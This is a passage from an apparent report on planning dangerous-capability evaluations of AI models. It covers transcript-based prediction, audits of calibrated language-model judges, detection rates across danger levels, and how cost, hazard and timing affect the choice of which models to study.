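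Transcripts are another source of cheap evidence, because the developer already has them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took benchmark items that the best earlier models had all solved and tested whether the way a newer model solved them predicts how it would do on harder ones. In the main test, seven or eight earlier models served as references for each group of eight new ones. Using language-model judges to compare pairs of correct transcripts cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 relative to a weak baseline, which gave every new model the references' average capability.

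Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which is the most serious kind of error. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did not beat the baseline in four of ten periods. Transcripts could help a developer choose which model to study next, but a reassuring transcript is weak evidence that a study can be skipped.

A partial study can also serve as an audit. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrates a cheap language-model judge against a small set of more expensive labels from GPT-5, then collects a few more GPT-5 labels for each new system to check whether the calibration still holds. This tests agreement between two AI judges. One of the five systems in the paper was deliberately unhelpful. The calibrated scores overrated it by 0.31, the audit detected this, and the method did not report a level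 for it. A few attempts at the network exercise could provide a similar audit for a new candidate. But an estimate from five attempts has a standard error of at least 0.9 in log-odds, so it would reveal only a gross failure of the curve.

The value of a middle test depends on what it can detect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger each can reveal, with detection rates that vary by level. If most of the tests covered mild dangers, severe ones would be poorly monitored. A developer could cause this problem by replacing an anchor study with several short exercises, since short exercises mostly test early steps.

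### Cost, hazard and timing

The formulas treat all studies as equally expensive. If costs differ, the best number of studies at each end of the range is proportional to that end's prediction weight divided by the square root of the cost of a study there. If the study at −5 costs a quarter as much as the one at 5, the 6 to 1 split becomes 3 to 1.

Costs are hard to predict. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 having an agent write and publish an iPhone app. Writing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to the agent checking whether Apple had finished its review. An Anthropic experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. Across the open-world tests that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, costs spanned four orders of magnitude and had no clear relation to difficulty, so a pilot run is the best way to estimate the cost of a study.

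The same calculation can include a penalty for hazard. A laboratory trial of the strongest model without safeguards gives dozens of people practice using its advice, and an autonomous network exercise needs reliable containment. Studying a model that scores 5 instead of one that scores 7 loses about a quarter of the gain if the line relating benchmark scores to study results is straight. If the line may curve, the safer study loses half the gain, and a developer who chooses it should lower the maximum score it will clear.

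Access to old models is often impossible to recover once they are withdrawn, as METR found when it changed its tasks, but it is easy to secure beforehand. The 6 to 1 design needs only one weak model, so a developer could keep frozen copies of one weak and one middling model, with the scaffold and settings used to benchmark them.

Human trials take months to plan, so the developer often has to commit before the next flagship has any benchmark scores. By the variance formula, studying the flagship can still be the better choice if the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 7 and the model scores 5.5, the variance at 7 falls to 0.55, slightly lower than it would be after a study of the known model at 5. If the model scores 8.5, the variance falls to 0.40. Committing early also helps the calibration curve, because nobody can have picked the model for its alarming or reassuring benchmark scores.
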